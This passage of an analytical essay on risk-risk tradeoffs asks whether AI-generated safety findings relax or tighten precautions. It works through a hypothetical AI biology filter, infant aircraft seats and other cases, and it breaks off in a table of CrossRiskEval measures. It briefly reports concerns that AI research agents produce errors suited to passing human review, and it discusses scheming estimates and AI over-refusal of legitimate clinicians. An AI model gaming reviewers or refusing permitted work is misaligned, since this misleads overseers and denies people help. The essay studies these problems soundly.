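# Risk-risk tradeoffs and the problem of telling whether a safety finding relaxes or tightens precautions

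## What it means for a finding to relax or tighten safety

A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which lowering one risk raises another. For example, aspirin relieves a headache but may upset the stomach, and cleaning up a toxic waste site protects the neighbours but endangers the cleanup crew. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) applied the medical term "iatrogenic", which describes an injury caused by treatment, to government regulation. He used two terms that he and the policy scholar John Graham had set out in a 1995 book. The *target risk* is the risk that a safeguard, or precaution, is meant to lower, and a *countervailing risk* is one that rises because of the safeguard. Wiener thought it "almost sure" that the previous thirty years of regulation had helped more than it hurt, but he also thought that agencies could do much better if they paid attention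 to the risks they were creating. Wiener (2020) described a shift in the field from managing one target risk at a time to managing several together.

AI systems now do part of the research on AI safety, and they produce more of it than people can check carefully. Reviewers could focus on results that would loosen a precaution. To do that, they would have to tell whether a result loosens or tightens safety, and when reducing one risk increases another, there may be no clear answer.

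### Why sort results by direction

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that invent and test ways of training bad behaviour out of other models. The agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) raises a similar worry about ordinary engineering, that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as the company's Claude models write it.

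Some observers think the human-review bottleneck is already weakening. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI-produced work could overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to follow it. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Reviewers may also lose their checking skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) presents a model in which better automated checking lowers the return to human checking skill. In one illustration, an organisation with a very informative automated checker misses 8.8 percent of errors on average, but 78.5 percent at the moment when an interruption follows a long working spell.

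Because careful human review is scarce, a *direction-based review rule* reserves extra human checking for AI-generated results that would relax a precaution, while other results get the ordinary amount. The rule exists because a mistaken relaxation can let harm happen before anyone notices the mistake, and some harm is permanent. The losses from a mistaken tightening are mostly time, money and convenience, which people can usually get back.

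In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a research programme in which AI agents help estimate how likely the next AI system is to be "scheming", meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone catches the error. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors in AI-written research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to spot, because training rewards work that looks right to human judges.

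Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the burden of proof in this field "sharply asymmetric and precautionary" because many of the plausible harms are irreversible. On this view, a safety claim should need stricter evidence as the possible failures get more severe and harder to undo. The direction-based rule instead depends on whether a precaution gets looser. The two tests agree when all the dangerous mistakes come from loosening precautions. They differ when a precaution can itself do permanent harm, for example by keeping urgent information from a doctor.

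### The finding, the proposed change and the effect

People who say a "result" relaxes safety tend to conflate three things. A *finding* is a claim about the world, such as "this filter stops few attacks". A *proposed change* is the action that someone uses the finding to support, such as removing or replacing the filter. The *effect* is which risks would rise and which would fall if the change were made.

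A finding doesn't raise or lower any risk until somebody acts on it, and people can act on the same finding in different ways. A company that learns its filter stops few attacks might drop the filter or buy a better one. A reviewer who receives only the finding, with no proposal attached, therefore can't apply a rule that treats relaxing precautions differently from tightening them, and has to ask what the finding would change.

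Working out the effect of the proposed change takes still more information. A test of how often a filter blocks attacks measures one risk, or a proxy for it. It does not count the people the filter wrongly refuses, although removing the filter would affect them too. So a reviewer may have strong evidence for the finding but very little for the effect, which is what the label describes.

### Tightening, relaxing and mixed changes

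To define the labels precisely, we can list the risks under a given option as r = (r1, ..., rn), where each entry is the expected harm from one hazard over some fixed period. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) likewise write a language model's risks as a vector and compare the vector before and after applying a defence.

Let r be the list under the present arrangement and r′ the list after the proposed change.

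- The change is *tightening* if r′i ≤ ri for every hazard i, and r′i < ri for at least one.
- The change is *relaxing* if r′i ≥ ri for every hazard i, and r′i > ri for at least one.
- The change is *mixed* if at least one entry rises and at least one falls.

If no entry moves, the change has no direction.

With a single hazard, "relax" and "tighten" work as they do in everyday speech, because any two different numbers can be ranked. For example, 6 is less than 10. Lists of numbers cannot always be ranked this way. The list (6, 3) is lower than (10, 1) in its first entry but higher in its second, so neither list is lower throughout. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

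Wiener's diagram shows both kinds of pair. It plots protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. A curve, the "risk protection frontier", runs through the best combinations that a society can reach with limited resources. Wiener uses airbags as an example. At point A on the curve, powerful airbags save adults but kill some children. At point B, weaker airbags kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Moving between A and B in either direction is a mixed change. Point C, on a higher curve, represents a new "smart" airbag that does better for both groups, so moving to C from either A or B is tightening. Wiener calls such an outcome *risk-superior* because it lowers both risks.

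Under these definitions, adding a hazard to the list can turn a relaxing or tightening change into a mixed one, but it can never turn a mixed change back, because the risks that moved in opposite directions are still on the list. A team that looks harder for side effects will therefore tend to find more mixed changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a change moves every one of n risks and that each is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The chance that all of them move the same way is 2 × (1/2)^n, which is one half for two risks, one quarter for three and one sixteenth for five. These figures are not estimates, because real hazards are not independent and many changes leave most of them unchanged.

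When some risks fall and others rise, a reviewer can still compare the overall risk by adding the entries into one total, but this requires a common unit. Meng and colleagues say the absolute values of their nine risk scores should not be compared across dimensions, because each dimension measures a different sort of behaviour. Even with a common unit, adding assumes that a fall in one risk may offset a rise in another, which is partly a moral question.

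### A filter on biology questions

In a hypothetical example, a company adds a filter to its AI assistant that refuses biology questions a would-be poisoner or weapon-maker might ask. On a common scale of expected harm per year, the filter cuts harm from misuse, the target risk, from 10 to 6. It also refuses clinicians who have good reasons to ask about dangerous infections, and the harm from their going without answers, the countervailing risk, rises from 1 to 3.

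Suppose someone proposes removing the filter. If only misuse counts, the list's one entry goes from 6 to 10 and the change is relaxing. If both hazards count, the list goes from (6, 3) to (10, 1) and the change is mixed. If the two harms can also be added, the total goes from 9 to 11, so removal is a net rise in risk. This last result depends on weighting the two harms equally. If a unit of harm from refusing clinicians weighed more than twice as much as a unit of misuse harm, removing the filter would lower the total.

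Suppose the proposal to remove the filter came out of a finding by an AI agent: "the filter refuses many clinicians". The company could instead narrow the filter to catch fewer kinds of question, or keep it as it is and exempt users who have proved that they work in medicine. With invented figures for these two options as well, the choices look like this.

| Option | Misuse | Refused clinicians | Total | Change from the present filter |
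|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | 6 | 3 | 9 | none |
| Remove it | 10 | 1 | 11 | mixed |
| Narrow it | 7 | 1.5 | 8.5 | mixed |
| Exempt verified users | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | tightening |

The finding is the same in every row. Removing the filter and narrowing it are both mixed changes, but one raises the total and the other lowers it. On these figures, exempting verified users is a tightening change because it lowers the clinicians' risk and raises nobody's, although it sounds like a loosening because some people no longer face a check. If thieves steal a few verified accounts and misuse harm rises to 6.2, the exemption is mixed too. A reviewer who sorted by the wording of the finding, which is critical of a safeguard, would classify all three proposals as relaxing.

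A real counterpart to this example is *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by someone who works on a Lassa fever vaccine and has run into the biological safety limits on AI models. The essay says that AI models should have biological safeguards, but ones that lower the true biological risk without impeding research on endemic disease. That proposal is closer to the last two rows of the table than to removing the safeguards.

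### Four choices that fix the label

Even when everyone agrees on what a proposed change is, whether it is labeled as relaxing or tightening safety depends on the choice of baseline, the hazards counted, the people counted and the response expected. Somebody makes these choices for every label, often without writing them down. If the agent that produced the finding also makes them, it influences how closely people will check its own work.

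The baseline is the situation against which a reviewer measures a change. Counting misuse alone, the narrowed filter, with misuse at 7, is relaxing compared with the present filter, where misuse is 6. It is tightening compared with no filter, where misuse is 10. A company that has run the full filter for a year would naturally compare with 6, while one about to launch a new model with no filter might compare with 10, and both comparisons are valid.

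The reviewer needs the figures with and without the safeguard to make either comparison. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that AI companies should publish both sets of test results. If a company tests its model only with the safeguards on, nobody can tell how much risk would return if they failed or someone bypassed them. If it tests only without them, the model may look safe merely because it is not very capable yet, and nobody learns whether the safeguards would be good enough for a stronger one.

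The size of the countervailing risk also depends on the baseline. In a footnote on toxic waste sites, Wiener remarks that the danger to cleanup workers is the difference between the risk of the cleanup job and the risk the same workers would have run in some other job. In the biology example, the filter causes 2 of the 3 units of harm by refusing clinicians. The other unit existed before anyone installed the filter, perhaps because the assistant gave some clinicians poor answers. An analyst who attributed all 3 units to the filter would overstate the benefit of removing it by 50%.

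The label also depends on which hazards a team counts. In the example, leaving the clinicians off the list turns a mixed change into a relaxing one. Some teams would treat wrongful refusals as an inconvenience, a matter of product quality. Meng and colleagues count them as a risk, which they call "exaggerated safety", and their vector includes the share of harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses alongside toxicity and misuse. A team that follows them will label many changes "mixed" that another team calls relaxing, even if the two teams agree on every measurement.

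Omissions can also favour the opponents of a safeguard. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz criticised analysts of risk tradeoffs for looking for the extra harms a regulation causes while ignoring its *ancillary benefits*, which are reductions in risks other than the target risk. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust made the air cleaner, as intended, and also reduced deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. An analysis that omits such benefits is always biased against regulation. Suppose the biology filter also stops some people from treating serious infections at home on the assistant's advice, lowering a third harm from 2 to 1. Removing the filter then changes the list from (6, 3, 1) to (10, 1, 2). The change is still mixed, but the total rises from 10 to 13, which makes the case against removal one unit stronger than it was with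 two entries.

Whether a change tightens or relaxes safety can depend on how people are grouped, even when the hazard stays the same. According to government figures that Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives by early 1997 and killed 32 children. If all passengers are counted together, deaths fell by 132, which makes the airbag a tightening change. If children are counted separately, it is a mixed change, provided that few of the 164 were children. Wiener describes airbags as saving adults and killing children, which suggests that few were, but the figures cited do not break the 164 down by age.

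The same thing can happen with the exemption for verified users. Suppose that of the 3 units of harm from refusing clinicians, 2 occur at large hospitals and 1 at small clinics whose staff cannot produce the paperwork. The exemption might reduce the harm at hospitals from 2 to 0.3. But if it also puts clinic staff through an identity check that they always fail, the delay might raise the harm at clinics from 1 to 1.2. The total for clinicians is 1.5, as in the table, so a reviewer who groups all clinicians together would classify the change as tightening, while one who separates hospitals from clinics would classify it as mixed.

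The split is a plausible concern. The Lassa fever essay raises the possibility that AI safety standards will affect researchers unevenly, with those in poorer countries facing the sharpest conflict between access and protection. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a study of AI in scholarly publishing, describes a similar problem among authors and reviewers, where sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while its false alarms continue to harm ordinary users.

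How people will respond is the hardest of the four to settle, because it requires a forecast. Wiener notes that a ban on one hazardous pesticide or food additive may lead producers to use a hazardous substitute. In the filter example, the fall in misuse harm from 10 to 6 assumes that the people the filter stops give up. If most of them instead switch to a rival's unfiltered model, taking 3 of the 4 units of misuse harm with them, the filter cuts misuse harm across all models only from 10 to 9. Removing it then changes the list from (9, 3) to (10, 1), and the total falls from 12 to 11, whereas under the original assumption it rose from 9 to 11. If all 4 units move to the rival, misuse harm stays at 10 whatever the company does. Removing the filter then helps the clinicians and hurts nobody, so it is a tightening change by the definitions above.

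That extreme case is probably rare, and people's responses can also favour keeping the filter. News of its removal might attract attackers who had never bothered to try, which would push misuse harm above 10. Some clinicians will reword a refused question until it gets through, so 3 is too high for the harm the filter does them, while others may turn to a worse source, which would make 3 too low. Testing the filter alone cannot supply these numbers, because someone would have to find out where refused users went and what they did there.

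## Listing the risks a precaution creates and the extra risks it removes

Before anyone can label a proposed change as tightening, relaxing or mixed, a reviewer needs a list of the risks the safeguard raises and the risks, other than its target, that it lowers. Both kinds are easy to miss because people who work on one hazard have little reason to think about another, and some effects appear only after the public changes its habits.

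### Four kinds of countervailing risk

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

Rascoff and Revesz collected examples that fit each of the four boxes. After regulators banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, because of a cancer risk, consumers switched to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer too. This is an offset, because the same people face the same harm. Treating children's pyjamas with the flame retardant Tris was a substitution, because it protected the children from fire but raised their risk of some cancers. Removing white asbestos from a school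 stirs up fibres that would otherwise have stayed in place, and the removal workers breathe them, so the risk transfers from pupils to workers. Costly safety rules for nuclear power may lead to a transformation, in which a country turns to other dangerous ways of making electricity that harm different people in different ways.

*Risk versus risk*, Tumney's review of the book, lists the book's nine case studies, which include oestrogen therapy, licensing elderly drivers, drinking water and lead recycling.

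The two questions help a reviewer decide whom to consult. If the new harm is of a different type, the team that built the safeguard probably lacks the expertise to measure it. Rascoff and Revesz think this helps explain why government agencies overlook side effects, since each agency specialises in its own hazards. If the harm falls on different people, data about the people the safeguard protects will not include it. An offset is the easiest of the four to add up, because both harms are measured in the same unit and nobody loses for another person's benefit.

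### How a safeguard creates a new risk

The typology describes where a new risk ends up. Asking how a safeguard could create risks helps to find unnoticed ones. Rascoff and Revesz sort tradeoffs by the chain of events between the safeguard and the harm, and they think the evidence for a link tends to weaken as the chain lengthens.

In the shortest causal chain, the safeguard itself does the harm. Medicine has many examples. Rascoff and Revesz cite a study in which care injured patients in 3.7 percent of hospital stays and 14 percent of those injuries were fatal, or about one death in every 190 stays. A safeguard can also do harm directly by taking away something useful. Restricting sodium nitrite, a food preservative that can cause cancer, could increase the risk of botulism, which it prevents. A reviewer should therefore ask what benefits the restricted thing provided.

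Regulators have sometimes resisted listing the risks a precaution creates. Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but it also blocks some ultraviolet light. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its ozone limits in the 1990s, opponents said it should have considered the extra skin cancers and cataracts. The EPA replied that the law let it consider ozone only as a pollutant. In 1999 a federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Stephen Williams found it "bizarre" that a health law would limit the agency to considering half of a substance's health effects. The EPA then studied the blocking effect, and in 2001 it judged the possible harm negligible compared with the benefits of the new limits. Two economists complained that it had given the evidence too little weight. Still, the case shows that a side harm can belong on the list even if it turns out to be too small to matter.

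Other harms depend on what people do instead. In 1992 the same court heard a challenge to a fuel economy standard for cars. The challengers argued that the standard would make large cars more expensive, so some buyers would choose smaller cars or keep their old ones, both of which were less safe. Judge Williams held that the regulator had not considered this argument adequately. Judge Abner Mikva, dissenting, thought the regulator had considered it and reasonably rejected it. Neither judge doubted that such a switch could count as a harm caused by the standard.

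People may also keep doing the same thing but take less care. The economist Kip Viscusi calls this a "lulling effect". He argued that child-resistant caps on medicine bottles led some parents to think they no longer had to store medicines out of reach.

Safeguards can also cut off information, a route that Rascoff and Revesz do not list separately. In the hypothetical biology filter, clinicians lose the answers they asked for. The company loses information too, because a refused user who moves to a rival's model asks the next question where the company cannot see it. A reviewer should ask who will stop learning something, or stop reporting it, once the safeguard is in place. (Rascoff and Revesz's remaining category, deaths caused by the cost of regulation, matters mainly when someone is choosing how to divide money between hazards.)

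### Child seats on aircraft

A long American dispute about babies on aeroplanes is a good practice case because the figures are public and simple enough to recalculate. US rules let a child under two fly on an adult's lap. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, has wanted a rule requiring a restraint for every infant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which would have to make the rule, agrees that a baby is safer in a proper seat. But parents would have to buy a ticket for that seat, and the FAA thinks some would drive instead, which is more dangerous for the whole family.

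Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, asked how many families could switch to driving before the rule did more harm than good. They began with the deaths that seats would prevent. Children under two boarded American flights about 6.5 million times a year. Between 1982 and 2001, 27.7 people died per 100 million boardings, and 30 percent of the deaths were in crashes that somebody survived. The researchers assumed that a seat could help only in those crashes. They gave a restrained child half the average passenger's risk of dying, and a child on a lap 2.5 times the restrained child's risk, or 1.25 times the average. The seat therefore removes 0.75 of an average passenger's risk:

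6.5 million × (27.7 / 100 million) × 0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.405 deaths prevented a year.

Next come the road deaths. Newman and colleagues estimated that a family would drive an extra 300 miles for each flight it gave up, so if every family switched, they would drive 1.95 billion extra miles a year. The national average was 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Newman and colleagues raised that rate by half because a family car carries more people, then multiplied it by about 0.29 because parents of small children tend to be careful, sober drivers who use safer roads:

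1.95 billion × (1.5 / 100 million) × 1.5 × 0.294 ≈ 12.9 road deaths a year.

Families who drive also avoid the risk of dying in an air crash. With three people in each family, that saves 3 × 6.5 million × (27.7 / 100 million) ≈ 5.4 lives a year. The net cost if everyone drove is therefore 12.9 − 5.4 = 7.5 deaths. Since the extra deaths rise in proportion to the number of families who switch, the break-even share is

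0.405 / 7.5 ≈ 5.4 percent,

which is the figure that Newman and colleagues published. If more than about one family in twenty took the car, more people would die under the rule than without it.

The break-even share rises to about 13 percent with 200 extra miles per flight instead of 300. It drops to about 1 percent if the parents drive no more safely than the average motorist. The researchers thought the break-even share was unlikely to be above 15 percent. They did not estimate how many families would switch, but they cite a 1995 FAA model that put the share at about 20 percent. At that rate, the base-case figures give about 1.1 extra deaths a year.

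In a 1995 report to Congress, the FAA estimated that a rule would save about five infants in ten years but cause a net increase of 82 deaths. Critics challenged its assumptions about fares and about how many families would drive. In 1999 the Department of Transportation redid the analysis, assuming that families would cancel or shorten the longest trips and that those who switched to driving would tend to be small families. It found less harm on the roads, but still a net increase in deaths. The FAA withdrew its plan for a rule in *Child Restraint Systems* (2005), even though most of the roughly 150 public comments had supported one. It said that the commenters had not supplied data showing that the side effect would not happen.

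The most detailed version is the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011). The agency reviewed airline accidents from late 1979 to August 2011 and found three infants whom a seat would have saved, the last of them in 1994. Newman and colleagues' estimate of 0.4 such deaths a year would imply about eight in twenty years at the traffic levels they used. Traffic was lighter in the earlier years, but their estimate still seems to overstate the rule's benefit. The FAA allowed for one life saved every 10 to 15 years. It also calculated that the average family group would pay 45 percent more to fly, and assumed that a third of families would drive instead on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, 14 percent of families would switch, adding 6.4 billion miles of driving and 72 road deaths in ten years.

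One of the FAA's inputs does not match its source. To allow for careful drivers, the agency multiplied the road death rate by 0.53 and attributed this figure to Newman and colleagues. In their paper, 0.53 is the adjustment for driving on rural interstate highways, which the FAA had already allowed for by using interstate death rates. Their adjustments for the driver's age and sobriety are 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.42. Using 0.42 lowers the total from 72 deaths to about 57. The FAA's conclusion still holds by a wide margin.

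The switching rates are the weakest part of the calculation. The FAA conceded that nobody had established how readily families switch from flying to driving. It reasoned that most people already drive on short trips, so a third of those who fly might switch to driving. But families who fly 300 miles have already chosen not to drive, though it is cheaper, perhaps because they are in a hurry or dislike long drives, so they may be less likely to switch than the average traveller.

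The break-even calculation makes this less of a problem because it doesn't require the exact share. If 14.2 percent of families switching causes 72 deaths, then one death corresponds to about 0.2 percent, or one family in 500. Even if seats saved four infants a decade, as Newman and colleagues' estimate implies, the break-even share would be only 0.8 percent. A 45 percent price rise would very likely make at least that many families switch.

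#### The NTSB's objection

The NTSB's staff did not accept this reasoning. In *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004), they looked at periods when Americans flew less, especially after the attacks of September 2001, instead of relying on the models. Between 2000 and 2002, domestic air travel fell by 8.3 percent and driving rose by 4 percent. Yet motor vehicle deaths among children under five fell from 539 to 472 (12.4 percent). The staff concluded that they had no evidence of extra risk to young children when people moved from planes to cars.

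Looking at real behaviour is sensible, but this comparison is too coarse to detect the disputed effect. Suppose that infants made up 1 percent of the 56 million lost boardings and that all their families drove instead. Newman and colleagues' method would then give about one extra road death a year, counting parents as well as children. An increase that small would not be noticeable in a total that fell by 67 for other reasons. The staff thought that better use of child seats in cars explained much of the fall. Some of their other points are stronger. They noted that more than a quarter of airline seats were empty in 2003, so airlines might have been able to offer infant seats cheaply, which would have kept more families flying. Discounts alone might not have been enough, though. The FAA's 1995 report estimated that even if infants paid only a quarter of the full fare, enough families would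 drive to cause a net increase in deaths. By 2011, flights were 83 percent full, according to the FAA, which left less room for discounts.

Both agencies have kept their positions. An NTSB official told CNN (2025) that the board was still pushing for a rule but had not persuaded the FAA, which encourages child seats but does not require them. Kaufman (September 2026) writes in the blog post *Allow Carriers on Planes* that lap travel is still legal, and he praises the FAA for considering what parents would do if it were banned. He thinks the agency should apply the same reasoning to soft carriers, which strap a baby to a parent's chest. The FAA forbids them during take-off and landing because it believes some restraints put a child in more danger than a parent's arms do, but according to Kaufman, the study behind that policy did not test soft carriers.

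Sorting by direction goes badly wrong here. "Require a seat for every infant" adds a safeguard, so a direction-based review rule would give it only ordinary checking. But by the definitions of tightening and relaxing it is a mixed change, because it lowers the risk to infants in the air and raises the risk to families on the road. On the FAA's figures, it also causes a large net loss of life. Its place in Graham and Wiener's table depends on how the harm is defined, although the deaths are the same either way. If the harm is "death in a transport accident", the extra infant deaths on the road are an offset, and the deaths of parents and other motorists are a transfer. If air crashes and car crashes are different types of harm, these are a substitution and a transformation respectively.

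Newman and colleagues report that the FAA modelled a policy of letting parents reserve an adjacent seat for an infant whenever a flight had room. The agency found this much better than a mandate, because the baby gets a seat and the family has no new reason to drive.

### When people take less care

*Risk compensation* is the tendency to take more risks when one feels better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to car-safety regulation by taking more risks, which had cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Critics who reanalysed his data found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates from before the regulations. Later research has found risk compensation in many settings, but it usually cancels less than half of a safeguard's direct effect.

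Researchers compared two Canadian provinces to test whether wearing seat belts makes people drive less carefully, an effect called risk compensation. Belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent in Newfoundland when police began enforcing a belt law, but hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The researchers observed how fast people drove, how closely they followed other cars, whether they stopped at amber lights and how they turned across traffic. Drivers in the two provinces changed in similar ways, except that the newly belted Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. A 1994 study, however, found that people drove faster and less carefully when belted.

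The evidence for a large offset is stronger for anti-lock brakes. A Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet, and over three years those cabs crashed slightly more often than the others. Several studies found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and braked later. A 2004 study found that the brakes reduced collisions between vehicles by 18 percent but increased run-off-road crashes by 35 percent. Drivers may respond more to better brakes than to seat belts because the brakes let them go faster with the same feeling of control, while a belt protects them only once they have crashed.

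A safeguard still reduces risk if people offset only part of its benefit by taking less care. Suppose a safeguard would lower a risk from 10 to 6 if nobody changed their behaviour. If people cancel 40 percent of that gain by taking less care, the risk falls to 7.6 instead. It rises above 10 only if their reduced care adds more risk than the safeguard removes. "People will just be less careful" is therefore a weak argument for removing a safeguard unless somebody has measured how much people's behaviour changes.

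The exception is when the carelessness endangers someone else. If belted drivers go faster, pedestrians face more danger and get no protection from the belts, so even a small increase in speed would mean that a seat-belt law harms some people while protecting others. The geographer John Adams made this argument in Britain in the early 1980s. But a later analysis of American data from 1985 to 2002 found that higher belt use went together with fewer pedestrian deaths.

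The child-seat case gives a much worse result than a typical case of risk compensation because the seat's benefit is so small that even a minor side effect can outweigh it. If every family drove, the net road deaths would be about 18 times the deaths prevented in the air. A parent who drives to avoid buying a seat exposes three people to a new hazard, while the seat would protect only one of them from a very rare accident.

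### Electricity prices and warnings on medicines

Japan shut down its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people therefore used less electricity, that more people died in very cold weather, and that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. In Graham and Wiener's terms this is a transformation, because the new risk fell on people in cold homes far from any reactor.

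The target risk of the shutdown was another accident, since the Fukushima accident had already happened. The regulator therefore had to weigh the deaths from higher prices against the likelihood and size of a future accident. The comparison with Fukushima does not do this. A full list would also include the extra deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, which count against the shutdown.

US regulators put a boxed warning, the most prominent kind a medicine can carry, on antidepressants because of evidence that the drugs might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. They hoped doctors would watch their patients more closely. In a 2024 review, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded that young people instead received less treatment for depression after the warnings, and that suicide attempts and deaths rose. If they are right, the harm is an offset. It also involves lost information, because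 doctors can't notice a crisis in teenagers who have stopped seeing them.

This evidence comes largely from comparing trends before and after the warnings, so anything else that changed young people's mental health in those years could account for part of the apparent effect. Critics have also objected to using drug poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts, because some poisonings are accidents. The child-seat estimates have a different weakness, since nobody has observed the rule in operation. A reviewer judging whether a side harm is real should ask which of these two kinds of evidence supports it.

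### The case that tradeoff analysis leans against regulation

All three examples are about side harms, and each makes a safeguard look worse. Rascoff and Revesz argue that this pattern arises because analysts look for extra harms and leave out ancillary benefits. They see no convincing reason to expect such benefits to be rarer than harms, and give examples from several fields. Limits on greenhouse gases also reduce ordinary air pollution. Wetlands built to treat wastewater also provide wildlife habitat. Doctors first used aspirin for pain and fever, and later found that it lowers the risk of heart attacks.

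The second part of their argument is that institutions favour side harms over side benefits. They think government agencies tend to ignore both when drafting a rule. The draft then goes to a White House office that reviews regulations and, in their account, has a reputation for opposing them. Opponents can later challenge the rule in court. Both the review and the court challenge make side harms more likely to be raised than side benefits, so an agency that ignored both at first could still finish with a one-sided list. Rascoff and Revesz therefore want agencies to study side benefits when they first draft a rule. They also question whether the evidence for lulling effects and for deaths caused by regulatory costs is sound enough to use.

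Graham and Wiener defended the focus on side harms by pointing to the incentives of officials and interest groups, but Rascoff and Revesz reject this argument. Neither side could settle the matter by counting cases. Whipple wrote in *Redistributing Risk* in 1985 that nobody knew how common risk shifts were, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without any conspicuous shift. Examples show that side benefits exist, but not how often they occur or how large they are compared with side harms.

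In the child-seat calculation, families who drive instead of flying avoid air crashes, which saves 5.4 lives a year if all of them switch. An analyst who forgot this side benefit would divide 0.405 by 12.9 and get a break-even share of 3.1 percent instead of 5.4 percent, making the rule look considerably worse than it is. Newman and colleagues included this benefit but left out several others, some of which they mention: fewer injuries to infants in turbulence, fewer injuries to passengers hit by a loose child, and less worry for parents and crew. On a related point, the NTSB's staff noted that passengers must stow their bags for take-off but may hold a baby of the same size and weight.

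These omissions favour the opponents of the rule, as Rascoff and Revesz would predict. But the omitted benefits would have to be large to justify the rule. On the FAA's figures, they would need to be worth about 71 lives a decade, or 56 with the corrected adjustment for careful drivers. On Newman and colleagues' figures, with a fifth of families switching, they would need to be worth about 11. Neither the researchers nor the NTSB's staff estimated these benefits. The analysis also leaves out some harms, including serious injuries, which are far more common than deaths on the road. The FAA estimated that the rule would lead to about 1,400 more serious injuries in ten years.

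In the Japanese case, the omitted effects include both harms and benefits of the shutdown. Counting the extra air pollution from fossil fuels makes the shutdown look worse, while counting the somewhat smaller amount of fuel burned because of lower electricity use makes it look a little better. Some patients who avoided antidepressants because of the warnings would have suffered side effects without getting any benefit, so a study that counts only suicide attempts and deaths makes the warnings look worse than they were. Rascoff and Revesz's criticism applies to all three cases to some degree, but it doesn't show that the final answer is wrong in any of them.

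Their point about institutions also applies to research by AI agents. If a company asks an agent what is wrong with its biology filter, the agent will search, perhaps very thoroughly, for harms the filter causes. Someone has to ask separately what other benefits the filter has.

### A checklist, and when to stop

A reviewer can guard against a one-sided list by pairing each search for a side harm with a search for the matching benefit.

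| Side harms: what could get worse? | Side benefits: what else could get better? |
|---|---|
| Does the safeguard itself injure anyone? | Does it protect anyone from a hazard besides its target? |
| What good was the restricted thing doing? | What other harm was the restricted thing doing? |
| What will people use instead, and how dangerous is it? | Will some people switch to something safer, or give up a risky activity? |
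| Will people take less care because they feel protected? | Will the safeguard remind them to take more care? |
| Who will stop receiving or reporting useful information? | Who will learn about a danger they would have missed? |
| Who outside the protected group will face more risk? | Who outside the protected group will face less? |

The list could go on for ever, because every effect has further effects. Rascoff and Revesz quote two risk analysts who asked where one should stop modelling, and Wiener calls this the "optimal stopping problem". One workable rule is to stop when the missing entries could not plausibly change the decision. In the filter example, removing the filter raised total harm from 9 to 11, so missing entries could reverse the comparison only if together they favoured removal by more than 2 units. If they could reasonably favour it by half a unit at most, the reviewer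 can stop. The search should go equally far for risks created and extra risks removed, so an analyst who traces a price rise to a car crash should trace a side benefit through as many steps.

Newman and colleagues named several facts that more research could establish, such as the average size of the families and how far they would drive, but advised against doing the research. They thought better figures had almost no chance of changing the conclusion, because even if no family switched to driving, a $200 round-trip fare for each infant would mean spending about $1.3 billion for every death prevented.

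When the two sides are nearly equal, a reviewer usually gains more from measuring an uncertain entry than from adding new ones. If 5 percent of families switched, the rule would be close to break-even in Newman and colleagues' base case, and a good estimate of the switching rate would help more than adding a tenth or eleventh hazard to the list.

The label needs its own stopping rule, because a longer search tends to turn up more mixed changes and even a tiny rise counts. The reviewer can address this by setting a minimum size, the same for rises and falls, below which an entry does not affect the label, and writing it down before the search begins. A reviewer who picks the minimum afterwards can easily choose one that gives the preferred label.

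## AI safeguards that lower one risk and raise another

The FAA had to estimate how many families would drive if every infant needed a plane seat, because it couldn't observe the effects of a rule that did not exist. Side effects inside an AI model are easier to observe. Researchers can ask a model the same questions before and after they add a safeguard, and compare the answers. This doesn't work for effects that depend on what people do next, such as whether a hospital's network goes down because a model refused to help the people defending it. Researchers have to infer whether the refusal would lead to that harm.

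### Testing a safeguard on risks it was not meant to change

Meng and colleagues designed CrossRiskEval, a procedure that applies a safeguard to a language model and then measures risks other than the one the safeguard targets. They used nine measures in three groups, and a higher score on any measure means more risk.

| Group | Measure | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | How toxic an automatic rater finds the replies |
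| Safety | Misuse | Share of harmful instructions the model does not refuse |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Share of harmless questions it refuses |
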